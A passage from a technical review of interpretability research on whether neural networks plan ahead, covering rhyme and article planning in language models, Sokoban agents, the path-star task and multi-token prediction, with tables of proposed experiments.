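| "height" | "day and the night" | "the ages they sing" | 66% |

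In the last example, the score difference remained slightly negative after patching, so the original continuation still scored higher. The four couplets show that these heads matter, but not that they handle every rhyme. Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models rely on so few heads.

Hanna and Ameisen traced a similar route in the larger Qwen-3 models, using transcoder features:

1. Features for the rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line, along with features that mark the end of a line of verse.
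2. When the second line is nearly complete, "near end of line" features become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line.
4. The model activates the same rhyme features in the second line, and they raise the scores of words with that sound.

The researchers tested several of these steps. When they multiplied the "near end of line" features by five early in the second line, the models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Reversing and amplifying those features reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets selected because the models had originally rhymed them correctly. Redirecting just five heads away from the end of the first line also reduced accuracy substantially, though by less.

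The circuits in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3 therefore follow the same outline. Each model represents the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, attention heads carry it to the second line, and later processing selects a word that fits. The five heads in Gemma-3-27B add a copying step that Qwen-3 seems to lack. These heads do a different job from the two in Gemma-2-9B, so the difference in number is not evidence that the two Gemma models read the rhyme differently.

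The extra copy may not be essential. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model rhymed and prepared for the rhyme fairly well with access to either one, though it prepared best with both. It did poorly when both were blocked.

### Is looking back at the rhyme word planning?

A model could write a couplet without planning if it attended to the first rhyme word when generating the second. Patching the last word of the first line would still change the rhyme, because it would change the information the model attends to. In the earliest layers, this is almost the same as editing the prompt. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, patching "joy" in place of "bliss" in layer 1 produced a new line ending in "toy". Any model that rhymes should respond to such a change, whether it selects the second rhyme word in advance or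 only when generating it.

Successful steering at the last word is therefore weak evidence of forward planning. The activation there encodes the sound of a word the model has already read. It also helps determine a future word, but so does every earlier word the model takes into account. This matters for the claim by Maar and colleagues that implicit planning is universal, because in most of their models steering worked well only at the last word, typically in the lower layers.

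The line break is more informative because it has no rhyme of its own. Gemma-3-27B must have moved the rhyme information there, and changing it affects a word the model has yet to write. But the stored information could be just a copy of the sound "-ight", which the model uses when it reaches the end of the next line. This would help the model rhyme without choosing the final word in advance. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that patching might insert information that the model would not normally read from that position.

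Features for a particular future word would be better evidence of a plan, and Haiku had these for "rabbit". Maar and colleagues looked for something similar by steering two Gemma models at the line break towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme. This changed the probability of a given word by up to 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and up to 50 in Gemma-3-27B. The larger model may therefore store more than the rhyme sound, though the result comes from one prompt and the steering vectors were based on only a handful of other prompts.

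A plan for the sound would also count as more than a lookup if it affected the words chosen before the rhyme. Ma and Rui scored only the final word, so they didn't test this. Their prompts also included the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so no plan could have influenced those words. Their results show where a rhyme can be changed, but not whether models plan backward from it.

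### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

The other two studies tested whether models choose earlier words to prepare for the rhyme, and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues had 23 models fill in the last word of a couplet's second line without seeing the first line. All 23 chose the original rhyme sound more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models chose the new sound about as often as they chose the original sound for ordinary lines. The steered and ordinary lines began from the same kinds of first line, so it is unlikely that the couplet's subject alone suggests the rhyme.

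Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines generated by a Qwen-3 model. At the end of each first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for another sound. Qwen-3 14B then used the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, compared with its normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. In the larger models, the words leading up to the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain. The researchers then removed the last word from both the original and altered second lines and had the model finish each while they kept steering it. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original.

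Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering in their test, so the wording was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, so the model still had strong information about which rhyme to use, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues could also detect a slight preference for the right sound, while Hanna and Ameisen were looking for a clear advantage over the original line.

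Hanna and Ameisen also ran their test without steering. The models nearly always produced the original rhyme when given the original wording, but only about 60% of the time when given the altered wording. This could mean that the original wording led toward that rhyme. However, the researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly the first time, which inflates the score for the original wording.

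The findings could be compatible if models start preparing a rhyme only a few words before they write it. Hanna and Ameisen found that some Qwen-3 circuits contain features for a specific rhyme word just before the model writes it, as with "night" in "in the night". The two heads in Gemma-2-9B also act mostly near the end of the line. In "sun and rain", the words "sun and" make "rain" likely even without the first line, so Maar and colleagues' test would detect the preparation even if the model had not planned the whole line.

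Hanna and Ameisen tested these word features by amplifying them while the models continued ordinary stories. One model, steered towards "dream", wrote that a boy "had a recurring dream". But even in Qwen-3 14B, only about 10% of the steered texts contained the word, remained coherent and led up to the word in this way. The researchers judged by hand whether a text led up to the word, and they are cautious about the result.

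Planning may sometimes start earlier. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B towards an "-ight" rhyme in one couplet, the model's preferred continuation changed right after the opening word "Now". This suggests that the rhyme can influence more than the final phrase, though it doesn't show that the new words lead towards the rhyme.

### What the studies still disagree about

The table shows how the tests differed.

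| | Lindsey and colleagues | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen | Ma and Rui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6 to 14 billion | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion |
| Couplets | A small set of poems | 200 test lines with ten rhyme sounds | 985 first lines on 43 topics | Five prompt pairs for patching |
| Intervention | Suppress or inject word features | Add the average difference between two sounds | Rescale rhyme features | Copy activations from another prompt |
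| Position | Line break | Last word or line break, whichever worked best | End of the first line | Last word and line break separately |
| What they measured | The planned word and those before it | The rhyme, and whether the wording makes it likely | The rhyme, and whether new wording favours it | The rhyme only |
| Conclusion | Haiku plans specific words | Implicit planning is universal | Qwen-3 plans forwards but rarely backwards | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

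Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies use "planning" to mean different things. All the open-model studies are consistent with a model storing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and retrieving it later. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning. Ma and Rui use the term "planning site" only for a position where changing the stored rhyme redirects the output. Their conclusion about planning, however, focuses on the line break, and they treat reliance on the last word as conditioning on earlier text.

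The disagreement about Qwen-3 is harder to resolve because the two studies that looked for backward planning in this family used different prompts as well as different tests. Maar and colleagues introduced the first line with "A rhyming couplet:" and let the model continue the text, while Hanna and Ameisen instructed the model to reply with the next line. Running both tests on the same Qwen-3 couplets would show whether the models prepare slightly for the rhyme, do so only with some prompts, or only appear to under one of the tests. The current evidence better supports a modest, probably short-range effect in Qwen-3 than planning of the whole line.

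Haiku still differs from most of the open models. Gemma-3-27B also uses the line break, but researchers have not shown that Gemma chooses a specific word there and builds a whole line around it. They have not run Maar and colleagues' test for preparation on Haiku either, so we don't know how often Haiku plans an entire line, despite the persuasive examples of it doing so.

### A claim about early commitment

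Jacopin proposes a broader pattern he calls prolepsis, in which a transformer makes a decision in its early layers, attention heads maintain it, and no later layer corrects it, even if it is wrong. He studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B with cross-layer transcoders and first presented the work as a replication of the planning site in Haiku.

In the main example, the model must finish a four-line poem in which "She wandered in the dark about" sets the rhyme for "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words rhyming with "about" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near five in a hundred million except when he injected the feature at the last position in the prompt, which raised it to about 46%.

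But the model predicts the next word at the last position, and the next word was "around". Injecting a feature there that promotes a word can raise that word's probability directly, without any plan. Hanna and Ameisen's definition would exclude this case because the planned word has to come at least one token later. In a correction published in July 2026, Jacopin renamed the position a "commitment site" and reported that the same intervention has no causal effect at the line break in either model. This fits the other studies, which found little use of the line break in most small models.

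Jacopin also reported that six methods without cross-layer transcoders failed to redirect the rhyme. Maar and colleagues, however, redirected rhymes in the Gemma and Llama families with a simple difference of averages, so Jacopin's failures don't show that such transcoders are necessary. Maar and colleagues intervened at the end of the first line, while Jacopin's main attempts targeted the last position in the prompt, which probably explains much of why their results differed. Jacopin's corrected paper limits its claim to the six methods tested.

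As further evidence for prolepsis, Jacopin compared rhyming with factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B. Five attention heads responded in at least two of four rhyming prompts, and none was among the top ten heads for factual recall. However, the model has 512 heads, so random sets of five and ten heads would usually not overlap. The strongest head for factual recall was also the strongest for one of the rhyming prompts. The experiment does not show that the two tasks share a pattern of commitment, and four prompts are too few to show that they use separate circuits.

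### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to short Python exercises. Gemma-2-2B planned in some exercises but improvised in similar ones, and it could switch between the two from one token to the next. It also improvised the ending of the carrot couplet, which Haiku had planned.

These results suggest that whether a model plans may be too coarse a question, even within one type of task. A model could prepare for a future token when the syntax makes it predictable and choose other tokens only when it reaches them. Some of the switching may come from the test, which can miss plans.

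Failing to find the right features is also weak evidence that a model has no plan. Jacopin searched 2.5 million transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B and found none specific to code, but Nainani and colleagues found planning for code in the same model using a different set of features. A survey using one set of auxiliary features could therefore mistake gaps in that set for differences between tasks or models.

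### Choosing an article

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a shorter test of planning. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits for this choice in Qwen-3, such as the one from the planned word "accountant" to "an". The planned-word features accounted for more of the influence when the model correctly chose "an" than when it failed.

Maar and colleagues found article planning in all 23 of their models, including some with only about a billion parameters. When they steered the models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", the models changed the article as well as the noun. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a" and that only models with 14 billion parameters or more consistently succeeded.

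These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues looked for a change in how often the models used each article, whereas Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the model chose the correct article without steering. A model can change in the right direction while still making many mistakes. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that small models could usually answer, and began each prompt with two examples, one with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave one example.

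The vector added in Maar and colleagues' article test could change the article without involving a planned noun. It is based on the difference between questions about eyes, which lead to "an", and questions about hearts, which lead to "a", so it could carry information about the article as well as the noun. Hanna and Ameisen addressed this more directly by changing the noun features themselves and testing how the effect reached the article.

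Maar and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B questions such as how many keys remain when four out of seven are lost, and began the answer with "Now there". On one prompt, steering the model from an answer of three towards an answer of one made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. Adding "is" to the prompt instead never produced "1", so the steering must have affected the number separately from the verb. But across all the test questions whose answer was three, the model switched to "1" only 9% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in about half the cases and never changed the number, so that vector seems to have influenced the grammar but not the planned answer.

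### Do rhymes and articles use the same circuit?

Rhyme and article planning probably use different circuits in Qwen-3. The article circuit starts from a particular word and affects the next token. The rhyme circuit starts from a sound at the end of an earlier line, and the model needs to track its place in the verse to know when to retrieve that sound. This difference is part of why Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan task by task.

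Maar and colleagues found a similar difference in Gemma-2-9B. The two heads that carry the rhyme contribute little when the model answers questions, and a head in a later layer appears more important. They conclude that the tasks use different circuits with a similar overall structure, in which attention brings in information about the planned ending and later MLPs use it to select words.

The difference in heads is good evidence for separate circuits but weaker evidence for separate algorithms. The model has to retrieve a rhyme from an earlier line, whereas an answer follows almost immediately after a question. That difference in distance and content could require different heads even if the model used the same general method. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models can keep the same algorithm for identifying the right name while the heads that carry it out change.

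Grammatical choices that look alike may use different circuits. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 on Chinese, where a measure word normally comes between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". They found features for planned nouns such as "bird" and "painting", but often none for the specific measure word. Swapping the planned-noun features between sentences produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. When they blocked the changes from passing through other features, the effect fell by about half.

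In the English article circuit, most of the effect passes through intermediate features. In Chinese, more of it may be direct, perhaps because some measure words are closely related in meaning to their nouns. This difference is tentative because the researchers used only ten Chinese sentences. In Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", they found few planned-word features, and changing them had little effect. The model's poor Spanish could explain that result without any difference in planning.

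Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium reuses much of one task's circuit for another, but no one has published a comparable figure for the overlap between rhyme planning and article planning. To measure it, researchers would need to find the important attention heads for both tasks in one model and test each set on the other task. So far, Maar and colleagues have reported only that the rhyme heads have a small effect on question answering.

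In both tasks, a planned word or sound influences the words before it. That is largely what backward planning means, so it doesn't show that the tasks share a more specific mechanism. Couplet circuits in different models resemble each other more closely. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3, attention heads retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line.

These models are well below the current frontier. Claude 3.5 Haiku was already a lightweight model when Lindsey and colleagues published their analysis in March 2025. The largest open model in the rhyming studies has 70 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen analyzed circuits in models of up to 14 billion. The strongest models of autumn 2026 are several generations newer, and outside researchers generally can't inspect their activations. Extrapolating to these newer models would be risky, since Gemma-3 showed no sign of using the line break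 at 12 billion parameters but clearly used it at 27 billion.

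## Under what conditions does planning emerge?

Size alone does not seem to explain planning, because the change in Gemma-3 between 12 and 27 billion parameters does not appear in Llama-3.1, even at 70 billion. To find out what makes a planning mechanism appear, researchers would ideally change one thing about how they build or train a network, keep the rest the same, and look inside each resulting network. Few published comparisons come close to this. Most compare networks that differ in several ways, or follow one network through training while many of its abilities improve together.

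### Varied tasks

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. This is stricter than most definitions of planning. The Sokoban-playing DRC might not meet it, because it gives no route an explicit score.

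Their main argument is about variety. Training can tune separate rules of thumb for each type of situation, or it can tune one search procedure that works out an answer in all of them. Suppose training has $N$ units of effort to spend on $m$ types of situation and puts $x$ units into the search procedure. The benefit in each situation can be written as

$$\frac{N-x}{m} + f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is how much the search procedure improves the answer. Effort spent on rules of thumb has to be divided among the situations, but every situation benefits from the search procedure.

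As an invented example, let $N = 100$ and $f(x) = 4\sqrt{x}$. With two types of situation, it is best to put 16 units into search. With four types it is best to put in 64, and with five or more, all 100. Real training doesn't allocate units like this, but the model shows why a varied task might favour search even when rules of thumb would need fewer resources for any single situation.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected a preference for compact solutions to favour search, much as John Wentworth later argued. A penalty on computation time would discourage search, because searching takes longer than applying a rule of thumb.

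Sokoban fits the argument well, because its levels vary widely and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. But neither Sokoban team trained matched networks on less varied levels, or on levels where mistakes are easier to undo, to see whether plans would still appear. Bush and colleagues list the environment's dynamics among the factors future work should examine.

There is better evidence about when a trained network benefits from planning. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that extra thinking time helped most on levels with long solutions. However, they compared different levels on one trained network, so the result doesn't show what made the network able to plan.

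The same task can also reward short-sighted behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that their network lost reward with every move and that later rewards counted for less in training, so training favored pushing boxes onto targets quickly. Both settings are easy to change, but comparing the two teams' agents can't isolate the effect of the move penalty because the agents differ in too many other ways.

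### What an agent with many goals must know

*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related theorem, that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the current state, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must accept goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then the hall". It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every such goal $\psi$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

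$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

The agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any policy could achieve. Under these assumptions, an observer can estimate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The estimates get better as the goals get longer and the agent gets more reliable.

For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens with probability $p$ on each push. The robot chooses between two goals by turning on a red or green lamp, then pushes the door 100 times. It succeeds with the red lamp if the door opens at most $k$ times, and with the green lamp if the door opens more than $k$ times. A perfectly reliable robot chooses the likelier outcome, so the lamp it turns on reveals which outcome that is.

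We then repeat the offer with different values of $k$. If $p = 0.7$, the robot chooses green for every $k$ up to 69 and red from 70 onwards. We infer from the switch that $p$ is about $70/100$. In general, the robot switches at a value of $k$ within 1 of $np$, so $n$ pushes give an estimate within $1/n$ of the true $p$. With 10 pushes, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.1.

We never looked inside the robot. A robot that simulates the door would pass this test, but so would one with an enormous table listing the right action for every goal. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's policy contains certain information, but not which circuit holds it. It doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could find the information or that the agent uses a model when it acts.

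A world model is also different from a plan. A network can represent how often a door opens without planning to go through it, and the map inside a maze-solving transformer does not specify a route.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not contain a world model of this kind, so the multi-step goals are essential to the result. The theorem doesn't cover the Sokoban networks, because they pursue one fixed goal and Sokoban has dead ends from which a player can't return. It gives a general reason to expect flexible agents to contain world models, but it doesn't explain why the DRC has path channels.

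### Architecture and computation

Bush and colleagues report that in Arthur Guez and colleagues' original experiments, extra ticks improved the DRC's performance and generalisation, and DRCs rivalled networks with specialised planning architectures. Later solve rates are consistent with this, since DRC(3,3) solves far more levels than a DRC with one layer and one tick.

That comparison changes the number of layers and ticks together, so it can't show which matters more. It also measures skill, which might come from better planning or from better rules of thumb.

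In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues note that their ResNet played worse than the DRC, even though each square's activations in the ResNet could depend on a much larger area of the board in one pass. This helps rule out the explanation that a network plays better simply because it can use information from more of the board. They treat the result as weak evidence against the idea that the DRC relies mainly on rules of thumb about a square's surroundings.

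The ResNet also had no memory between moves, so extra time to think would not help it, because it would repeat the same computation on the same board. DRC(3,3) builds on its earlier computation with each thinking step. Memory therefore lets a network spend more computation on a hard level, whether or not the network needs memory to plan.

Planning in Sokoban probably doesn't require recurrence or extra ticks, though both seem to help. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, in DRCs without extra ticks, and in DRCs with more ticks than usual. A DRC with one tick can still carry a plan from one move to the next, but the ResNet has to construct any plan afresh each time.

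They also found evidence of planning in a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small maze game, so planning isn't limited to box-pushing games. However, they say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Both games take place on a grid, and the DRC's architecture copies that layout, so a better test would use a game whose layout it doesn't copy.

Convolution isn't necessary for planning in general either, since the chess and tree-searching networks are transformers. Architecture may have more influence on which method a network learns and how far ahead it can look than on whether it plans at all. For example, the tree-searching transformer is limited to one level of the tree per layer.

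### When plans appear during training

Researchers can also save copies of a network during training and check when its plans appear. Since each copy has the same architecture and task, comparing them avoids many of the differences between separately trained networks.

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes for the planned movements of the player and boxes. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had five thinking steps. Probe performance and the benefit from thinking steps rose together, and the agent began to benefit reliably only once the probes could decode its plans fairly well.

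A second test checked whether the plans improved while the agent was thinking. For each checkpoint, the researchers compared the accuracy of the decoded plan at the first and fifteenth ticks of the thinking period. Checkpoints whose plans improved more also tended to solve more of the extra levels. This evidence is more specific because it connects the benefit to a change in the plan during the thinking period.

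But nearly everything about an agent improves early in training, so many pairs of measures would rise together. The 50 checkpoints are successive versions of one network, so they are much weaker evidence than 50 separate networks would be. The probe scores also depend on how the agent behaves, because the correct label for a square is whatever the agent later does there. An agent that often abandons its plan would get a poor score even if it represented the plan clearly.

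Researchers could partly address this problem by editing the plan at every checkpoint and seeing whether the agent follows the change. They could also train several agents and look for ones that learn to plan unusually early or late. If each of these agents began to benefit from thinking time around when it learned to plan, general improvement would be a less likely explanation.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed their own agent for much longer. They estimated the effect of planning at each point in training as

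$$\text{levels solved with 8 thinking steps} - \text{levels solved with none}.$$

Most of this effect appeared in the first 70 million of 2 billion steps, which roughly agrees with the other team's result even though the agents differ. After that, the effect kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The researchers suggest that the agent learned better rules of thumb for the medium levels, including when to push a box quickly and when to wait.

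The decline shows that the benefit from thinking time is an imperfect measure of planning. An agent might benefit less because it relies more on rules of thumb, or because it has learned to finish its plan within the normal number of ticks. Probing the later checkpoints could help distinguish these explanations. Bush and colleagues' checkpoints end at 50 million steps, too early to show whether the two measures diverge later in training.

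### Model size

Hanna and Ameisen's study of Qwen-3 comes closest to a controlled comparison of language models by size, because all the models belong to one family. In the article task, the smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved smoothly through the middle sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it.

The size at which models begin to plan depends on the task, even for choices one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models wrote "is" or "are" before saying how many animals were left. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always used "is" when the answer was one, while the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance. In the Spanish version of the article task, even the best model chose "la" in fewer than 60% of cases that required it.

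The number task also helps separate planning from knowledge. The smaller models gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied, even when this produced "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but didn't use the answer to choose the verb. The two largest models, however, often changed the number to agree with a wrong verb.

The activations offer part of an explanation. In the article task, the two smallest models had few active features for the planned noun. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had many when they chose "an" correctly, but noticeably fewer when they failed. The 14-billion-parameter model had many in both cases. This suggests that the middle-sized models had learned much of the circuit but didn't activate its first part reliably, which fits the earlier finding that amplifying those features corrected many of these models' mistakes.

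Even within one family, a larger model can differ in depth, width and details of its training. Each size also has only one pretraining run, so chance differences between runs could affect the trend. Training several models with different random seeds at each size, all on the same data, would be more informative.

### More information without more use

Probes suggest that scale affects rhyme representations in several model families. Ma and Rui trained two probes to predict the final rhyme word of a couplet, one from the activations at the line break and one from those at the next token. If a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, the first probe should do better. For each model, they took the largest difference in accuracy between the two probes across its layers.

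In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was indistinguishable from zero, but it was clearly positive in the largest model of each family. Probes trained on ordinary text could barely predict a token eight places ahead, so a general ability to read future words from activations does not fully explain the result.

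Choosing the layer with the largest gap slightly favours bigger models, because they have more layers and so more chances to produce a large gap by accident. This bias is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.38, but it makes the smaller differences less certain.

In causal tests, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the other rhyme, even when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer at the line break. Although rhyme information there became easier to read in all three families, most models did not come to rely on it.

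Size alone can't explain this difference, because Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes at the line break in Gemma-2-9B, while patching showed no such effect in the larger Gemma-3-12B. The architecture, the training data or the particular training run probably matters too. Ma and Rui don't establish why Gemma-3-27B differs.

Models can store a rhyme in places other than the line break, so these results show only when one version of the mechanism emerges. In Qwen3, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in 1% of completions at 0.6 billion parameters and 76% at 32 billion. Larger Qwen3 models make more use of the rhyme word, even though they do not move the rhyme to the line break.

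### How next-token training can hide the need to plan

The training objective may also affect whether a network learns to plan. Developers usually train language models with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if its own earlier predictions were wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argued that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead.

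The path-star task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from one starting node. The model receives the edges in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a small example with start S and goal F.

```
S → A → B → C
S → D → E → F
S → G → H → I
```

The correct answer is D, E, F. To choose D over A and G, the model has to work out which arm leads to F. But once training has supplied D, the model can predict the other two tokens without planning, by following the only edge out of D to E and then the only edge out of E to F.

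A model that learned only to follow edges would choose its first node at random. It would get that node right a third of the time and the other two right every time during training, so its average accuracy per token would be

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{3} + 1 + 1\right) \approx 78\%.$$

When the network had to write its own path, it would reach the goal only 33% of the time. If it first wrote A, it would follow the wrong arm to C. With longer arms, its accuracy during training would be even higher, but it would still be guessing which arm to take, which is the only real choice in the task.

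Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers and Mamba-based models failed in this way. The failure disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the answer, because the model could then start at the goal and follow edges back. They also tried teacherless training, in which the model has to produce the path without seeing the correct earlier nodes. Some models learned the task this way, which supports the researchers' view that the supplied nodes contributed to the failure.

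Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may similarly reduce the pressure on language models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training replaces it with "an", so the model never has to continue from its mistake. But training still penalises the wrong article, which gives the model a direct reason to anticipate the noun. The argument is probably stronger for longer plans, where an early choice may look equally good whether or not it leads to the intended ending.

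Teacher forcing doesn't make planning impossible, either, since the tree transformer learned its task one node at a time. Its trees also branched below the root, so the model faced choices at several points. The choices close to the goal were easier and may have helped it learn the harder ones. In the path-star task, the only choice is at the start, and the model has to trace a whole arm to make it.

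Arvid Frydenlund's 2025 work supports this explanation. He showed that ordinary language models can learn the path-star task when their training is suitably changed, and traced much of the difficulty to the fact that the task can't be broken into smaller ones. So failure on the standard version may be due more to how training presents the problem than to a general limit on what next-token models can learn.

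### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction gives a model a more direct reason to represent what comes later. At each position $t$, the model predicts the next $n$ tokens $x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+n}$ from the text up to that point. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

Setting $n = 1$ gives ordinary next-token prediction. With $n = 3$, a model at the start of the path-star example would have to predict D, E and F before seeing any of them. F is the goal, E is one step back from it, and D is two steps back. The extra predictions therefore break the problem into smaller steps that could help the model learn to choose D.

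Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues tested this objective on language models in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than a comparable next-token model on one coding benchmark and 17% more on another, and larger models benefited more. In 2025, Nagarajan and colleagues found that objectives covering several tokens also produced more varied and original answers on small tasks that require choosing a structure in advance.

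These experiments isolate the effect of the training objective better than comparisons between existing language models do, but they measure only the models' outputs. Better answers could come from planning or from better representations in general. Probes would be especially misleading here, because the objective directly rewards a model for making future tokens predictable from its current activations. To test for planning, researchers would need to change the representation of a later token and check whether the words leading up to it change to fit it.

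Wu and colleagues' work on pre-caching showed that ordinary training also provides some of this incentive. Multi-token prediction makes the signal more direct, so we should expect it to change how much a model prepares, but it won't necessarily create a new mechanism.

### Instruction tuning

After pretraining a model on general text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Maar and colleagues compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of nearly all their models. The instruction-tuned versions rhymed better, generally scored higher for backward planning, and responded more strongly to steering on questions where either of two answers would fit.

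These comparisons are fairly well controlled, since both versions come from the same pretrained model. But instruction tuning changes several abilities at once. A model that better understands the request for a couplet will rhyme more often, and Maar and colleagues found that all their rhyming measures rose and fell together. The higher planning scores may therefore reflect better rhyming more than a change in how the model plans.

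Instruction tuning also didn't create the use of the line break in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues found strong steering effects at the line break in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so the mechanism must have appeared during pretraining.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 base models were slightly better at choosing "an" from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, while the instruction-tuned versions were much better at choosing "is". The base models could do the arithmetic, so this wasn't simply a difference in mathematical ability. They think the training data explains the pattern, since sentences with articles resemble ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. They compared only the models' answers, so we don't know whether the underlying circuits changed.

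### Learning from the model's own choices

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could add pressure to plan if the model learns from text it has written itself (on-policy training), but they did not test this. A model that wrote "a" would have to continue from "a", and might receive less reward if it couldn't give the intended answer.

The Sokoban agents learned from the results of their own moves, which fits the suggestion. But this type of training isn't necessary for looking ahead, because Leela's policy network and the tree transformer both learned from examples. We can't tell whether either would have learned a stronger planning mechanism from the results of its own moves.

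Reinforcement learning might also move a language model's planning into the text it writes. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which learned to correct itself in its written reasoning. A model that can earn a reward by writing out a plan may have less need to hold one in its activations. A fair test would compare models that have room for written reasoning with models that don't, and on-policy training with ordinary training.

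### Experiments that would separate the conditions

Each experiment in the table changes one condition and would need several seeds per setting. Researchers would test the resulting networks by changing their plan representations.

| Condition | Evidence so far | Main confound | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | A theoretical argument, and plans in networks trained on 900,000 Sokoban levels | No matched networks with less varied training | Train the same DRC for equally long on small and large sets of levels |
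| Multi-step goals | A proof that sufficiently general agents contain a world model | The proof concerns behaviour, and Sokoban breaks its assumptions | Train identical agents on either immediate or multi-step goals in one environment |
| Recurrence | DRCs play better than a ResNet, but both show signs of planning | Memory, depth and weight sharing change together | Match the size and number of layers, and change only whether the layers share weights |
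| Training time | Plans and the benefit from thinking time appear together early in training | Most abilities improve over the same period | Edit plans at every checkpoint in agents that learn at different speeds |
| Model size | Larger Qwen-3 models choose articles and verbs better, and rhyme probes improve in three families | Depth, width and training details may also change, with one run per size | Train several sizes on identical data |
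| Teacher forcing | Models fail the standard path-star task, and some succeed without supplied nodes | The task has only one hard choice | Train with and without supplied nodes on graphs with different numbers of choices |
| Multi-token prediction | Better results on coding and on small tasks that require an early choice | Better representations could help without planning | Train matched models with different values of $n$, then change the planned token |
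| Instruction tuning | Higher rhyme-planning scores, but mixed results for articles and verbs | Models also get better at following the prompt and rhyming | Tune one base model on matched data with and without verse, then compare circuits |
| On-policy learning | Sokoban agents plan, but so do some networks trained on examples | Reward, data and written reasoning also differ | Start from one base model and train it on its own outputs or on another model's, with the same reward |

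## What comparison would show that different architectures share a planning mechanism?

Researchers have tested each kind of network differently, so it is hard to tell how much their findings agree. The table organizes the results by the functions a planner might need. "Causally shown" means that changing the relevant activations changed the outcome as predicted. "Only decodable" means that a probe could read the information but the network didn't appear to use it. "Absent" means that researchers could explain the network's performance without that function.

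| Function | Sokoban (DRC) | Chess (Leela) | Graph and maze transformers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Represents a future step | Causally shown | Causally shown | Causally shown | Causally shown, but only decodable at the line break in most models |
| Lets a later step shape the present choice | Causally shown | Causally shown | Causally shown | Causally shown one word ahead, disputed for whole lines of verse |
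| Encodes what each step leads to | Visible in the weights, with only a broad causal test | Causally shown | Causally shown for maze connections | Untested |
| Extends a plan step by step | Causally shown | Untested | Causally shown | Untested |
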